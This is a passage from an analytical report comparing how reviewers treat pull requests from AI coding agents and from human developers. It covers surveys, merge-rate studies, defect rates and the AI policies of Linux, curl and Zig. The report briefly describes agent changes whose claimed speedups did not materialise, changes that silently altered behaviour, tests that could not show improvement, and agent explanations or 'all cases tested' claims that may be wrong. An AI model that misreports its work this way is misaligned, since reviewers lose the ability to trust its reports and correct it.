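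The extra time may have come from using the prompt rather than from suspicion. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it, some going back and forth to check that the code did what the prompt asked. A task description beside a human colleague's code might have slowed them down too. The researchers also did not assess whether participants found more of the planted faults.

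Accurately labeling code as AI-written can improve how people check it. Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to validate and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only some of them where it came from. Those who knew searched more and performed better on some measures, but had a higher workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that participants were poor at recognizing machine-written code without help. It also warns that a label may stop attracting attention once nearly every change in a codebase carries it, which is increasingly common.

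### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe a much larger difference than the experiments on decisions suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Most knew AI-written changes well, and 49% had reviewed more than forty AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests by human developers and those "generated primarily by AI systems".

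Among respondents, 52.7% reported high or very high initial trust that the code in human pull requests was correct, compared with 15.5% for AI-authored ones. In a comparison of each person's two answers, 64.9% trusted the AI-authored changes less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more.

Respondents also said what they usually do when part of a change is probably right but they don't have time to verify it.

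| Usual response to the doubt | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Block the change until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| It varies | about 5% | about 5% |

Suppose a reviewer cannot tell whether the gift-card fix affects partial refunds. She will most likely ask for a test of that case if a colleague wrote the fix, but block the change if an agent wrote it. This seems odd at first, because an agent can supply a new test within minutes.

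A reviewer may not expect a passing test to settle much when an AI wrote the change. While 41.0% of respondents most often approved human changes because tests covered the risky behavior, only 23.8% gave that as their main reason for approving AI changes. The share who relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 28.5% for human changes to 55.2% for AI changes. An agent that has misunderstood a refund rule, for example, may write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. People do this too, but a colleague may be able to explain where the rule came from.

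The double standard does not apply to every part of a review. Missing or weak tests would make 47.7% of respondents stop reviewing a human change and 46.9% stop reviewing an AI one. About half used the same main criterion to approve both. Reviewers seem to apply their usual technical checks to AI code but are stricter about everything else.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a similar reluctance, based on another set of survey questions about AI-authored pull requests. Respondents were less willing to accept AI revisions without more explanation, even when the revisions had passed automated checks. Willingness dropped most for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Automated checks can easily miss a small change in behavior there, so the extra caution makes some sense.

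Both surveys probably overstate the effect of authorship. They always asked about human changes before AI changes. Rahman and colleagues put the two versions on the same page, which encourages people to think of a difference. The second survey's question about AI also mentioned an extra human explanation. That paper treats the differences it found as upper bounds.

### Why stated distrust exceeds the label effect

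Some of the gap exists because the surveys and experiments measure different things. An experiment holds the code constant, whereas a survey respondent thinks of all the human and AI changes she has seen. If the AI changes were worse, she can truthfully report trusting AI code less and still give two identical functions the same rating after reading them.

The author label also matters less when a reviewer reads the code and can catch most of its bugs. Suppose she expects a serious bug in 10% of a colleague's changes and 20% of an agent's, and notices 95% of such bugs in a short function. If she finds nothing, the chance of a bug is about 0.6% for the colleague and 1.2% for the agent, a difference hardly worth acting on. If she notices only 30% of them in a two-thousand-line change, finding nothing leaves a chance of about 7% for the colleague and 15% for the agent. She could therefore rate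 short snippets equally and still block the agent's large change, without changing her opinion of either author.

This would explain why experiments with short pieces of code find so little effect from labels. If so, labels should matter more as code gets harder to check, but the evidence is mixed. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, the label added more time on complex code, but Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported evidence that complexity changed the label's effect on decisions.

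Reviewers may also be poor judges of their own habits. The students in Huang and colleagues' study reported a bias against machines about three times as large as their gender bias, but Rahman and colleagues point out that the difference in how often they accepted machine-labeled code was small. With human labels, reviewers tend to underreport how much attention they pay to the author. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% said they had.

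*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 37 students. Labeling an author as senior or junior changed where the students looked but not what they decided, and they did not report being influenced. Engineers consider it respectable to be suspicious of machines but not to judge a colleague by her photo or pay grade, so people may exaggerate their suspicion of machines and overlook their bias toward colleagues.

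Familiarity could account for the difference between the Chinese and American experiments, but it does not explain the survey results well. Rahman and colleagues' respondents already had plenty of experience with AI-authored pull requests, and those with more experience reported only a slightly smaller drop in trust (a correlation of -0.13, at the edge of statistical significance). The kind of experience may matter. A developer who uses an agent herself knows what she asked for and can correct the result as she goes. Similar control made Dietvorst and colleagues' participants willing to use an imperfect model. Someone who reviews other people's agent code mostly sees finished changes, perhaps with many more waiting, so reviewing more of them may not increase her trust.

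**Autonomy** is a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Microsoft label described a human author with a tool, while the survey described changes that came mainly from an AI. People showed some resistance to Huang and colleagues' autonomous machine. But Singh and colleagues found no supported effect of labeling a revision as an AI's, and Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted an AI system working alone more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task. Schilke and Reimann suggest that shared authorship makes it unclear who is doing the work. Autonomy alone seems unlikely to double the share of reviewers who block a change when in doubt.

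**Missing context** fits the survey answers best. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-authored changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned a lack of knowledge about the project, the most common reason. If nobody wrote down that the shop's accountants treat promotional gift cards differently from purchased ones, an agent may not know it. Other common complaints were that the code's intent was unclear (29.7%), that nobody clearly owned it (29.7%) and that it looked right but was wrong (29.1%). The question asked what made these changes more difficult, so the percentages cover only respondents who found them harder.

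Context also affects how reviewers read strange code. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said of oddly complex human code that "they went through the effort of writing this, so there's probably a reason". The same code from an AI just looked strange to the developer. Treating identical code differently is not necessarily prejudice, because a person rarely writes twenty needless lines, while an agent can produce them with almost no effort.

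The label experiments mostly leave out context. Khojah and colleagues removed dependencies on other files so that participants could finish in time, and Butler and colleagues gave reviewers little beyond a short piece of code and its description. These choices are sensible for isolating the effect of a label, but they remove much of what reviewers say worries them.

A better test would use a change that depends on undocumented rules elsewhere in the codebase, and ask reviewers to merge or block it. The label could attribute the change to a colleague working alone, a colleague who used an agent, or an agent whose work no person had read. Half the reviewers in each group would also receive a reliable note on the relevant rules. If context is the main problem, the note should remove most of the difference in decisions between the labels. If reviewers object to machine authors as such, they should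 keep blocking the agent's change even with the note.

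## How agent-written and human-written changes compare in defects and acceptance

Reviewers' caution about agent code only roughly matches its measured quality. In public projects, automatic checks find about as many faults in agents' changes as in people's, but agents' changes are somewhat more likely to need a fix within a month. Maintainers, who decide what a project merges, accept agents' changes less often than human changes to the same project. Many of these figures describe agents from 2025, which are far less capable than today's.

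### Why raw merge rates mislead

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset collected from the code-hosting site GitHub. One release contained 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 of them from more popular projects and found that maintainers had merged 71%.

That average depends heavily on which agents people used and what they asked for. Nearly two thirds of the pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, which had an 83% merge rate, compared with 43% for GitHub Copilot. Across all agents, the rate was 84% for documentation and 55% for changes meant to make software faster. A firm could therefore raise its agents' merge rate just by having them write more documentation. Rejected pull requests also tended to be larger than merged ones.

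A rejection does not always mean that the code was bad. Ehsani and colleagues looked for the reasons behind 600 rejected pull requests. In 228 cases, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request, so some of these may also have contained bad code that went unnoticed. Another 142 duplicated other pull requests, 99 failed automated builds or tests, and only 19 had an implementation that was technically wrong.

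A merge also doesn't always mean that a second person approved the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that submitters had merged their own pull requests in 78% of merged agent cases and 58% of merged human ones. If a developer has Codex write the gift-card fix, the pull request appears under her own account, and she can usually merge it herself. Copilot and Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, open pull requests from a bot account, so someone else has to decide whether to merge them. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of agents by merge rate largely follows this difference in accounts. Codex's high merge rate may therefore reflect who does the merging as much as it reflects the code.

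### A comparison that reverses

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) dealt with several of these problems in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, a study of 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure as code. Infrastructure as code consists of text files that describe servers, networks and access rights for a tool to set up automatically. A careless change to such a file can open a private database to the internet.

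The researchers distinguished two kinds of agent. A disclosed agent's pull request shows its origin through the account that opened it or a signature in its description. A silent agent leaves traces only inside the commits, such as a line naming it as co-author. The researchers also separated out conventional bots, which mostly update the outside software that a project uses. Maintainers merged only 52% of the bots' pull requests, so counting bots as people would have lowered the "human" merge rate from 79% to about 69% and made both kinds of agent appear to do better than people.

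| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from people in the same repository | Same difference, screened sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (no agent trace found) | 199,343 | 78.9% | – | – |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points | −2.1 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points | −8.4 points |

The last two columns compare pull requests within the same repository (a project's store of code and its history) and adjust for pull request size, tool and month. The screened sample leaves out copies and demonstration projects and limits how much any one busy repository can contribute.

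Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall, but within the same repository, maintainers merge their pull requests slightly less often than people's. Their overall rate is high because developers tend to use them in projects that merge more pull requests in general. Maintainers merged 86.2% of human pull requests in repositories with silent agents, and 75.6% elsewhere.

Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than people even when they have a lower one in every project, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose a relaxed project merges 90% of human changes and 88% of agent changes, while a strict one merges 60% and 55%. If people split their work evenly between the two projects and agents do 90% of theirs in the relaxed one, the overall rates are 75% for people and about 85% for agents. A team that wants to know how an agent's change would fare against a colleague's therefore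 needs to compare merge rates within the same repository.

Even that comparison includes pull requests that were closed as routine housekeeping. Silent agents did 11.6 points worse than people on version upgrades, but at most 3 points worse on most other kinds of change. Barrak and colleagues read ten silent-agent upgrades that had not been merged and found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. But they also estimate that 29% of the human pull requests closed without a merge were never meant to be merged, compared with under 4% of those from agents. Leaving these out would raise the human merge rate more than the agents', so including them makes the gap look too small.

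### Disclosed and silent agents

In the screened sample, agents that disclosed they were AI did about six points worse, relative to people, than agents that did not. This difference may reflect a penalty for the AI label. The kind of change does not explain it, because adjusting for that left each group's gap with people unchanged.

When an agent's role is undisclosed, a developer has usually handled its work and may have corrected the code or discarded bad attempts before opening the pull request. Disclosed agents more often submit their work directly. Maintainers merged 86.6% of Copilot's pull requests when a developer pushed the commits, and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. These two groups differ in both the label and the developer's involvement, so the comparison cannot show which one accounts for the difference in merge rates.

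By contrast, changes made with Anthropic's Claude were merged at about the same rate whether Claude's part was undisclosed (88.3%) or disclosed (89.8%). A developer can submit Claude's work under her own name with a signature in the description, so she may have checked disclosed work before submitting it. These rates are not adjusted for other differences between the changes, but a strong dislike of the label should still have lowered the rate for disclosed work.

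Barrak and colleagues also read 60 agent pull requests that were closed without being merged. Only four were closed explicitly because an agent had produced the work, and all four involved disclosed agents. Another 27 had no recorded reason, so prejudice against agents could be more common than those four cases suggest. Experiments that randomly assign the authorship label give better evidence about prejudice, and most of those that used code found that the label had little effect on people's decisions.

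Differences between developers are unlikely to fully explain the gap in acceptance either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites work by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than human pull requests from the same developers. When maintainers gave a reason for rejecting the agent's work, it usually concerned the project's context. This fits reviewers' common complaint that agents don't know enough about the codebase.

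Farrag's own results give that complaint less support. If agents miss existing code more often than people do, reviewers should have to point it out more often, for example by naming a function that already does the job. Farrag checked 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests, and 6.5% of them named something in the repository outside the change. Farrag compared these with comments on human pull requests from most of the same repositories and found no robust difference. However, the method misses many such references, and it cannot detect when a reviewer explains an unwritten rule, such as one about refunds, in ordinary words.

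### Approval and the merge button

Qi and colleagues compared how 1,059 agent pull requests and 953 human ones moved through each step of review in five projects that received many of both. All the pull requests were opened between January and June 2025.

| Step | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Another account approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
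| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Once someone else had approved a change, who had written it made almost no difference to whether it was merged. More than half of the 39-point gap in merge rates reflects people who had the right to merge their own work and did so without approval. If unapproved human changes had been merged as rarely as unapproved agent changes, the overall human merge rate would have been about 57%. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were similar, at 39% for agents and 35% for people.

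The approval figures also combine projects with opposite patterns. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data, other people approved 72 of 169 agent pull requests but only 17 of 162 human ones, because staff mostly merged their own changes without asking. At crewAI, which makes tools for building agents, other people approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones. The overall result of 35% against 53% therefore averages very different rules and habits, and doesn't show how a typical project treats agents.

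One case at crewAI comes close to a natural experiment. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that, according to its description, duplicated some results. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days for inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The code clearly wasn't the obstacle. Devin's version seems to have failed more from neglect than hostility, since nobody had rejected it and the human version had an author who was around to get it merged.

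An agent's track record may affect acceptance more than its label does. Among 1,105 agent pull requests that aimed to make software faster, Qi and colleagues found that the merge rate rose from about a third to 70% as the project merged more of the same agent's earlier work. This could be because trust grows from shared history or because some projects simply welcome agents, and the researchers warn that their measure cannot separate the two explanations. They found no link between acceptance and whether the change came with tests or measurements, a worrying sign that trust may not follow evidence.

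Almost all the agent pull requests in the five projects came from Devin. In the larger sample, Devin also opened nearly all of the performance fixes in the first four months of 2025, and maintainers accepted almost none of them. From May, when other agents had arrived, the monthly acceptance rate for performance fixes was between 53% and 69%. The five-project figures therefore reflect how people treated one early agent and are a poor guide to how they would treat a current one.

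### Changes with no recorded human review

Many agent-written changes have no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev and found no recorded review for 61%. Another 23% had reviews only from other agents. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Someone may have reviewed a change without leaving a record. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, and a developer may have read her agent's work before opening the pull request. But some of these checks must have been very quick. In the study by Qi and colleagues, developers merged 306 performance fixes by their own agents, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written human comment.

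One of them was a change to wavesurfer.js, a tool that displays sound as a picture. Codex was supposed to store the result of a slow calculation so that zooming would not repeat it. The project's owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes. The code checks whether it has already stored a result for the current sound, but it never records which sound the result belongs to, so it repeats the calculation anyway. Timing the code once would probably have revealed this.

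*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that when people do review AI-generated code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than with human-written code. Agent code therefore seems to get either very little human attention or slightly more than human-written code gets.

### Faults that Barrak and colleagues looked for

Barrak and colleagues also compared the quality of the infrastructure code, which merge rates don't measure. They paired each agent pull request with a human one from the same repository and about the same time. Then they looked for six "sustainability smells", which are signs that a configuration may waste resources or be hard to maintain.

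The most common smell concerns Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool that records everything it has built. The record should be kept in a shared place, because if it exists only on one employee's laptop, a colleague who runs the tool may try to build the same servers again. Agents introduced a configuration without shared storage for the record in 7.7% of their pull requests, and humans did so in 7.6% of theirs.

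Across 2,645 pairs, 10.4% of agent and 10.3% of human pull requests introduced at least one of the six smells. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so a large difference is unlikely but a modest one in either direction is possible. The task mattered far more than the author. About 40% of changes that created new infrastructure introduced a smell, whether an agent or a human wrote them.

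This is good evidence of equality on a narrow point. A smell is not an outage or a security hole, and for a quarter of the smells they checked by hand, the researchers found a reason for the configuration in the code or repository. A security team would care more about access rights. Silent agents' pull requests appeared to widen these more often than human ones did (14.2% against 9.8%), but the researchers could not rule out classification errors as the cause.

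### Fixes and bugs after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared how often merged changes needed a fix. For example, if the gift-card change went live and miscalculated partial refunds, a second pull request might repair it. The researchers looked for bug-fix pull requests that came within 30 days of each merge and touched at least one of the same files. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgments, to decide whether each later pull request repaired the earlier change.

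By this measure, 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges and 2.34% of 4,063 human merges needed a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The comparison held the repository and period constant but not the size or type of the change. Larger changes have more places to go wrong, so if agents got the larger jobs, size could account for some of the difference. Working habits could also contribute, since someone using an agent may merge a rough version quickly and ask for a correction the next day, while a colleague working without one might have made the same correction before the merge. In the larger set of agent merges that the researchers followed, the same agent opened 70% of the fixes, which would fit that habit.

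Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found a result more favourable to agents. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from Python projects. A slightly smaller share of the agents' changes introduced bugs in all four periods examined, but the difference was statistically significant in only one period and was very small even then.

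Their method starts from commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "crash", and traces the repaired lines back to whoever last changed them. In an earlier test of the software they used, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug. Such errors make real differences look smaller. If agents caused bugs 1.6 times as often as people, and false alarms were equally common for both, agents' measured rate would be only about 1.2 times that of people. But random errors should not make agents look better than people, so the two studies disagree to some extent.

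The study of follow-up fixes identifies faults more convincingly, because each repair was compared with the original change. But it includes only 74 agent merges and 95 human merges that needed a follow-up fix. Both studies cover agents from 2025. Those agents were probably between slightly better and moderately worse than people, with moderately worse a little more likely.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which 22.7% of the issues that agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the code. An automatic code checker had flagged these issues, which ranged from real bugs to untidy style. Without the same figure for human-written code, it is hard to say whether 22.7% is high.

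Studies of later maintenance also disagree. Rahman and Shihab (cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) found that developers change agent code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those changes are corrections. Popescu and colleagues (cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) found that less agent code survives and that people rework it more. A low rate of change is ambiguous because people leave code alone both when it works and when nobody understands it.

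*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often agent and human pull requests contain particular security weaknesses. One is a hardcoded credential, such as a shop's payment password written directly into the code, where anyone who can read the file can copy it. Hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones, but the rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for Codex and Cursor. The agents may have worked on different kinds of project, so these rates don't reliably rank the products. They do suggest that a team should look at results for the agent it uses, since the average for all agents could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

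### Changes that do not do what they claim

A change can avoid all these faults and still fail at its purpose. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claimed figure, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. In one, a user permissions check began to ignore some rights that a role should have inherited. In another, a limit on how often each client could send requests stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active.

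In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests that came with these changes could run on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not show that anything had improved. The researchers chose changes that were practical to rerun, which favoured small ones. They did not rerun human changes for comparison, and people also write optimisations that achieve nothing. The results show that a merge is weak evidence that an agent's change works, but they do not show that it is stronger evidence for a person's change.

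### Whether the caution is justified

The comparisons of merged code exclude changes that reviewers blocked. If reviewers held agents to an unjustifiably higher standard than people, the merged agent changes should have been better than the human ones. In the study of follow-up fixes they were somewhat worse, which suggests that reviewers of 2025 agents were not too strict on the whole. Reviewers may have been slightly too cautious in the Python study, where the agent changes were about equal or slightly better. This test is rough because many merges involved no second person, and because it is hard to tell from averages what happened in the borderline cases where strictness matters.

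Some extra caution was therefore reasonable. But a difference of just over one fix per hundred merges seems too small to explain why reviewers say they are more than twice as likely to block an AI-authored change when in doubt. Their caution would make more sense if they feared that an agent's rare mistakes were much worse than a person's.

These studies cannot show whether that fear is justified. Like a time horizon, a count of follow-up fixes does not measure how much damage each fault did. Severe failures are also rare, and the follow-up study was too small to compare their rates. If one human change in 1,000 caused a serious outage and agent changes did so twice as often, a study would need about 23,500 merged changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The follow-up study included 2,012 agent merges, which would be expected to cause about four such outages.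 Barrak and colleagues had enough pull requests but did not trace what happened on live systems after the merge.

All of these comparisons use public codebases, so the results may also not carry over to private ones. An agent may do worse on a firm's private code because it is less likely to have seen that code in training, and the code may depend on unwritten rules. But it may do better because the employee who gives it a task usually knows those rules, is there to answer questions and wants the change to succeed. Devin's two-line deletion would probably not have gone unanswered for eight days if someone on the team had asked for it.

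A firm can make part of this comparison itself if it records which changes an agent wrote, including silent ones, and traces each incident on its live systems to the change that caused it. It should compare agents and people on changes of similar type and size in the same codebase, and restart the count after each major model update. Even a large firm may have too few severe incidents to compare rates between agents and people, but it could learn which kinds of change cause them.

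## Who answers for code when it fails

Reviewers may prefer human authors because a person can answer for the code. If so, we would expect them to accept an agent's code once someone agrees to answer for it. Reviewers' stated preferences and the rules of several open-source projects fit this explanation fairly well. A lack of shared history explains some of the remaining caution, especially towards strangers.

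### Why firms want a person behind each change

The argument for a responsible person has four steps:

1. When code fails on a production system, a firm needs someone to explain the failure, repair it and bear some of the consequences.
2. A colleague can explain and repair her change, and she can also lose standing or face a sanction because of it.
3. A coding agent can partly explain and repair a change, but it has no career or reputation at stake.
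4. So each change needs a person behind it.

Agents already do much of the repair work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced follow-up fixes to agents' changes and found that agents had opened most of them. Agents' explanations are less dependable. An agent can read its gift-card fix and give a plausible reason why the code ignores partial refunds, but that may not be why it wrote the code that way. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written summaries of agents' session logs left out or obscured important decisions. People forget and rationalise too, but a colleague can often name the accountant who told her about the refund rule.

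A colleague who could be sanctioned for mistakes has a reason to check her work before she submits it. Her assurance is also more informative, since she has something to lose if she is wrong. An agent faces no sanction if it writes "all cases tested" and is wrong. A team can cancel its subscription, which gives the supplier some reason to improve the agent, but losing one customer is a weak incentive to learn one shop's tax rules.

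But sanctions may matter less than this suggests. Many software firms hold "blameless" reviews after an outage and avoid punishing honest mistakes, because engineers who fear punishment hide what went wrong. These firms still want to know who owns each part of the system. They seem to value an owner more because she knows that part and is willing to fix it than because they can punish her.

None of the four steps depends on who wrote the code. A colleague who understands the agent's fix and puts her name to it can do everything in step 2. If a contractor writes a script and then leaves the firm, there may be nobody left who can explain it. The argument therefore supports giving each change a named human owner, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

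This conclusion fits the evidence from Microsoft, where a colleague remained the author and there was no detectable AI penalty. But having a responsible person may not remove every objection, since trust still fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments despite human review.

### What reviewers ask for

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* gives more direct evidence from the same 239 practitioners who reported blocking AI-authored changes more readily. Respondents could choose several conditions they apply before reviewing an AI-authored pull request in detail.

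| Condition or practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Automated checks or tests must pass first | 66.5% |
| The description or purpose must be clear | 56.9% |
| There must be evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| They look for an explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% |
| They apply the same criteria whoever wrote the change | 19.2% |
| They review AI-authored changes last | 13.4% |

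Many reviewers want a change to have a human owner, but more of them begin by asking whether it passes its tests and what it is for. Their open-ended answers showed a similar pattern. Of the 195 people who gave a usable account of how they communicate differently about AI-authored changes, 60.0% described asking for tests or other validation and 28.7% asking about human ownership.

The demand for an owner comes partly from the work of reviewing code. Since AI-authored pull requests became common, 77.8% of respondents had seen more pull requests that needed review. One respondent objected to changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. The paper calls this transferred work "reviewability debt". It builds up when a change looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear. For example, if an agent rewrites the whole checkout to fix gift cards,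 the reviewer has to work out which changes were necessary. A human owner could have split the change into smaller parts and answered questions about each one.

Visible effort also affects how much help reviewers offer. Of 128 people who gave usable answers about differences in effort, 57.0% described putting more effort into a review when the contributor had put in more. Respondents generally considered stricter treatment fair if the reason was missing effort or evidence rather than the use of AI alone.

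The survey gives mixed evidence on whether reviewers rely on shared history. Asked what makes a newcomer's AI-authored change credible, 82.4% of respondents rated a professional response to feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2% rated proper evidence of testing that way. Only 23.4% gave the same rating to an active GitHub profile, and 21.3% to a stated intention to contribute more. But a public profile is a poor substitute for having worked with someone, so this does not show that shared history is unimportant. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI work with little commitment to the project, 33.1% applied a stricter standard than they would to an established contributor.

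These are stated preferences, and the answer options may have suggested some of them. A better test would measure whether reviewers merge the same agent-written change more often when a known engineer promises to maintain it for six months.

### Linux and curl

Open-source projects are a useful test because strangers can submit code, and maintainers cannot discipline them as an employer could. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects and found AI policies in 118. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, unless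 requiring human involvement counts as a heavy restriction. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, most policies put code quality and reviewers' workload ahead of copyright.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-written code if a person takes full responsibility for it. The project's *AI Coding Assistants* requires that person to review all the code, check that it meets the licensing rules and add a "Signed-off-by" line in their own name. An AI agent must not add this line. An agent that finds a bug must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. The project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail.

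A contributor who signs off on a kernel patch certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. They do not guarantee that the code works, and the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty. If the change crashes other people's servers, the contributor is expected to explain and fix it and may lose the maintainers' trust, but normally doesn't owe compensation.

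Linux kernel developers agreed on human accountability at their 2025 Maintainers Summit and wanted contributors to disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). An earlier version of the kernel's rules therefore asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted changes. In *Re*, a message to the kernel mailing list, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for recording which model a contributor had used. Developers could find the affected code if a court ruled against the model's maker on copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a particular security flaw.

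The tag did not work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 commits in a recent version carried it, although developers probably used AI much more widely. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately left the tag out. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had defended the tag in July, later supported removing it. The current rules no longer include it but still ask contributors to be open about their tools. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected AI bans by sarcastically suggesting a ban on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. He argued that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use.

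The kernel has given up a formal author label but kept the requirement for a responsible person. This suggests that its maintainers value accountability more, although they might have kept the label if contributors had used it reliably. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, warns that without the label it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused later defects. Maintainers who cannot identify agents' work will also struggle to learn how far to trust it. The post also argues that the kernel's licence may become harder to enforce, because US copyright does not protect material that AI generated on its own. The law on that is still unsettled.

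The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, follow much the same principle as the kernel's developers. In *A human in control*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that the team members "stand for every bit of code we merge". His reasons are largely practical. Writing the first version is a small job compared with maintaining it for decades, and knowing how curl works helps him debug it and make better decisions. Stenberg considers human reviewers better than AI ones at keeping a change on track, but he finds that AI tools often spot one or two real problems after the human reviewers have run out of things to say. The curl team uses AI tools for review, but people decide what to merge.

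### Zig's bet on contributors

The Zig programming language has one of the strictest bans on AI. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits AI-generated code and text in the project's official spaces. Contributors also may not use AI to correct their spelling, translate a comment or find bugs. Even someone who fully understands an agent's fix and promises to maintain it cannot submit it, so a desire for accountability alone does not explain the rule.

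Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind Zig and helps to enforce the project's AI ban, explains the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* in terms of the history that maintainers and contributors share. Helping a newcomer with a first change often takes a maintainer longer than writing it alone, but the newcomer may become a trusted and productive contributor, so reviewing the change is a bet on the person. Trusted contributors are also expected to look after their code for some time after it is merged and to discuss how to correct any problems.

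Zig's maintainers expect a review to make the contributor more useful later, which is different from using the contributor's record to predict the quality of their next change. An agent may repeat a mistake in its next session, so a maintainer's explanation can be wasted on it. A team can reduce this problem by writing the correction into the agent's standing instructions, as one respondent to the review survey described. But those instructions don't produce another person who understands Zig well enough to maintain it.

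Cro's experience with AI contributions was mostly bad. Some code did not compile, and some newcomers sent ten-thousand-line changes. Others denied using AI but repeated its mistaken answers in discussion. He accepts that someone could in theory use AI and be a good contributor, but thinks betting on AI users is irrational when plenty of other people want to contribute. That is a reasonable rule for a small team that cannot review everything it receives, though it will exclude some people who would have learned just as much with an agent's help.

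Zig could also lose good code because of the ban. Willison (2026) reports that the developers of Bun, an Anthropic-owned tool for running JavaScript, modified Zig's compiler so that Bun compiled four times as fast. Because of the ban, they did not plan to offer the changes to Zig. A Zig contributor replied that the project would have rejected that change anyway, because it had consequences for the language itself. The case is therefore weak evidence of a real loss, but the ban does discourage people from offering such work.

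Zig's reasoning applies less directly to a firm that already employs its developers. The shop doesn't need to find a future colleague by reviewing the gift-card fix. But it may want its junior staff to understand the checkout well enough to maintain it in five years, which is harder if they only pass along an agent's changes.

Some bans have different motives. The steering committee of GCC, a widely used compiler, declines "legally significant" contributions made with AI and plans to review the policy in early 2027, according to It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*.

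### An author and a separate reviewer

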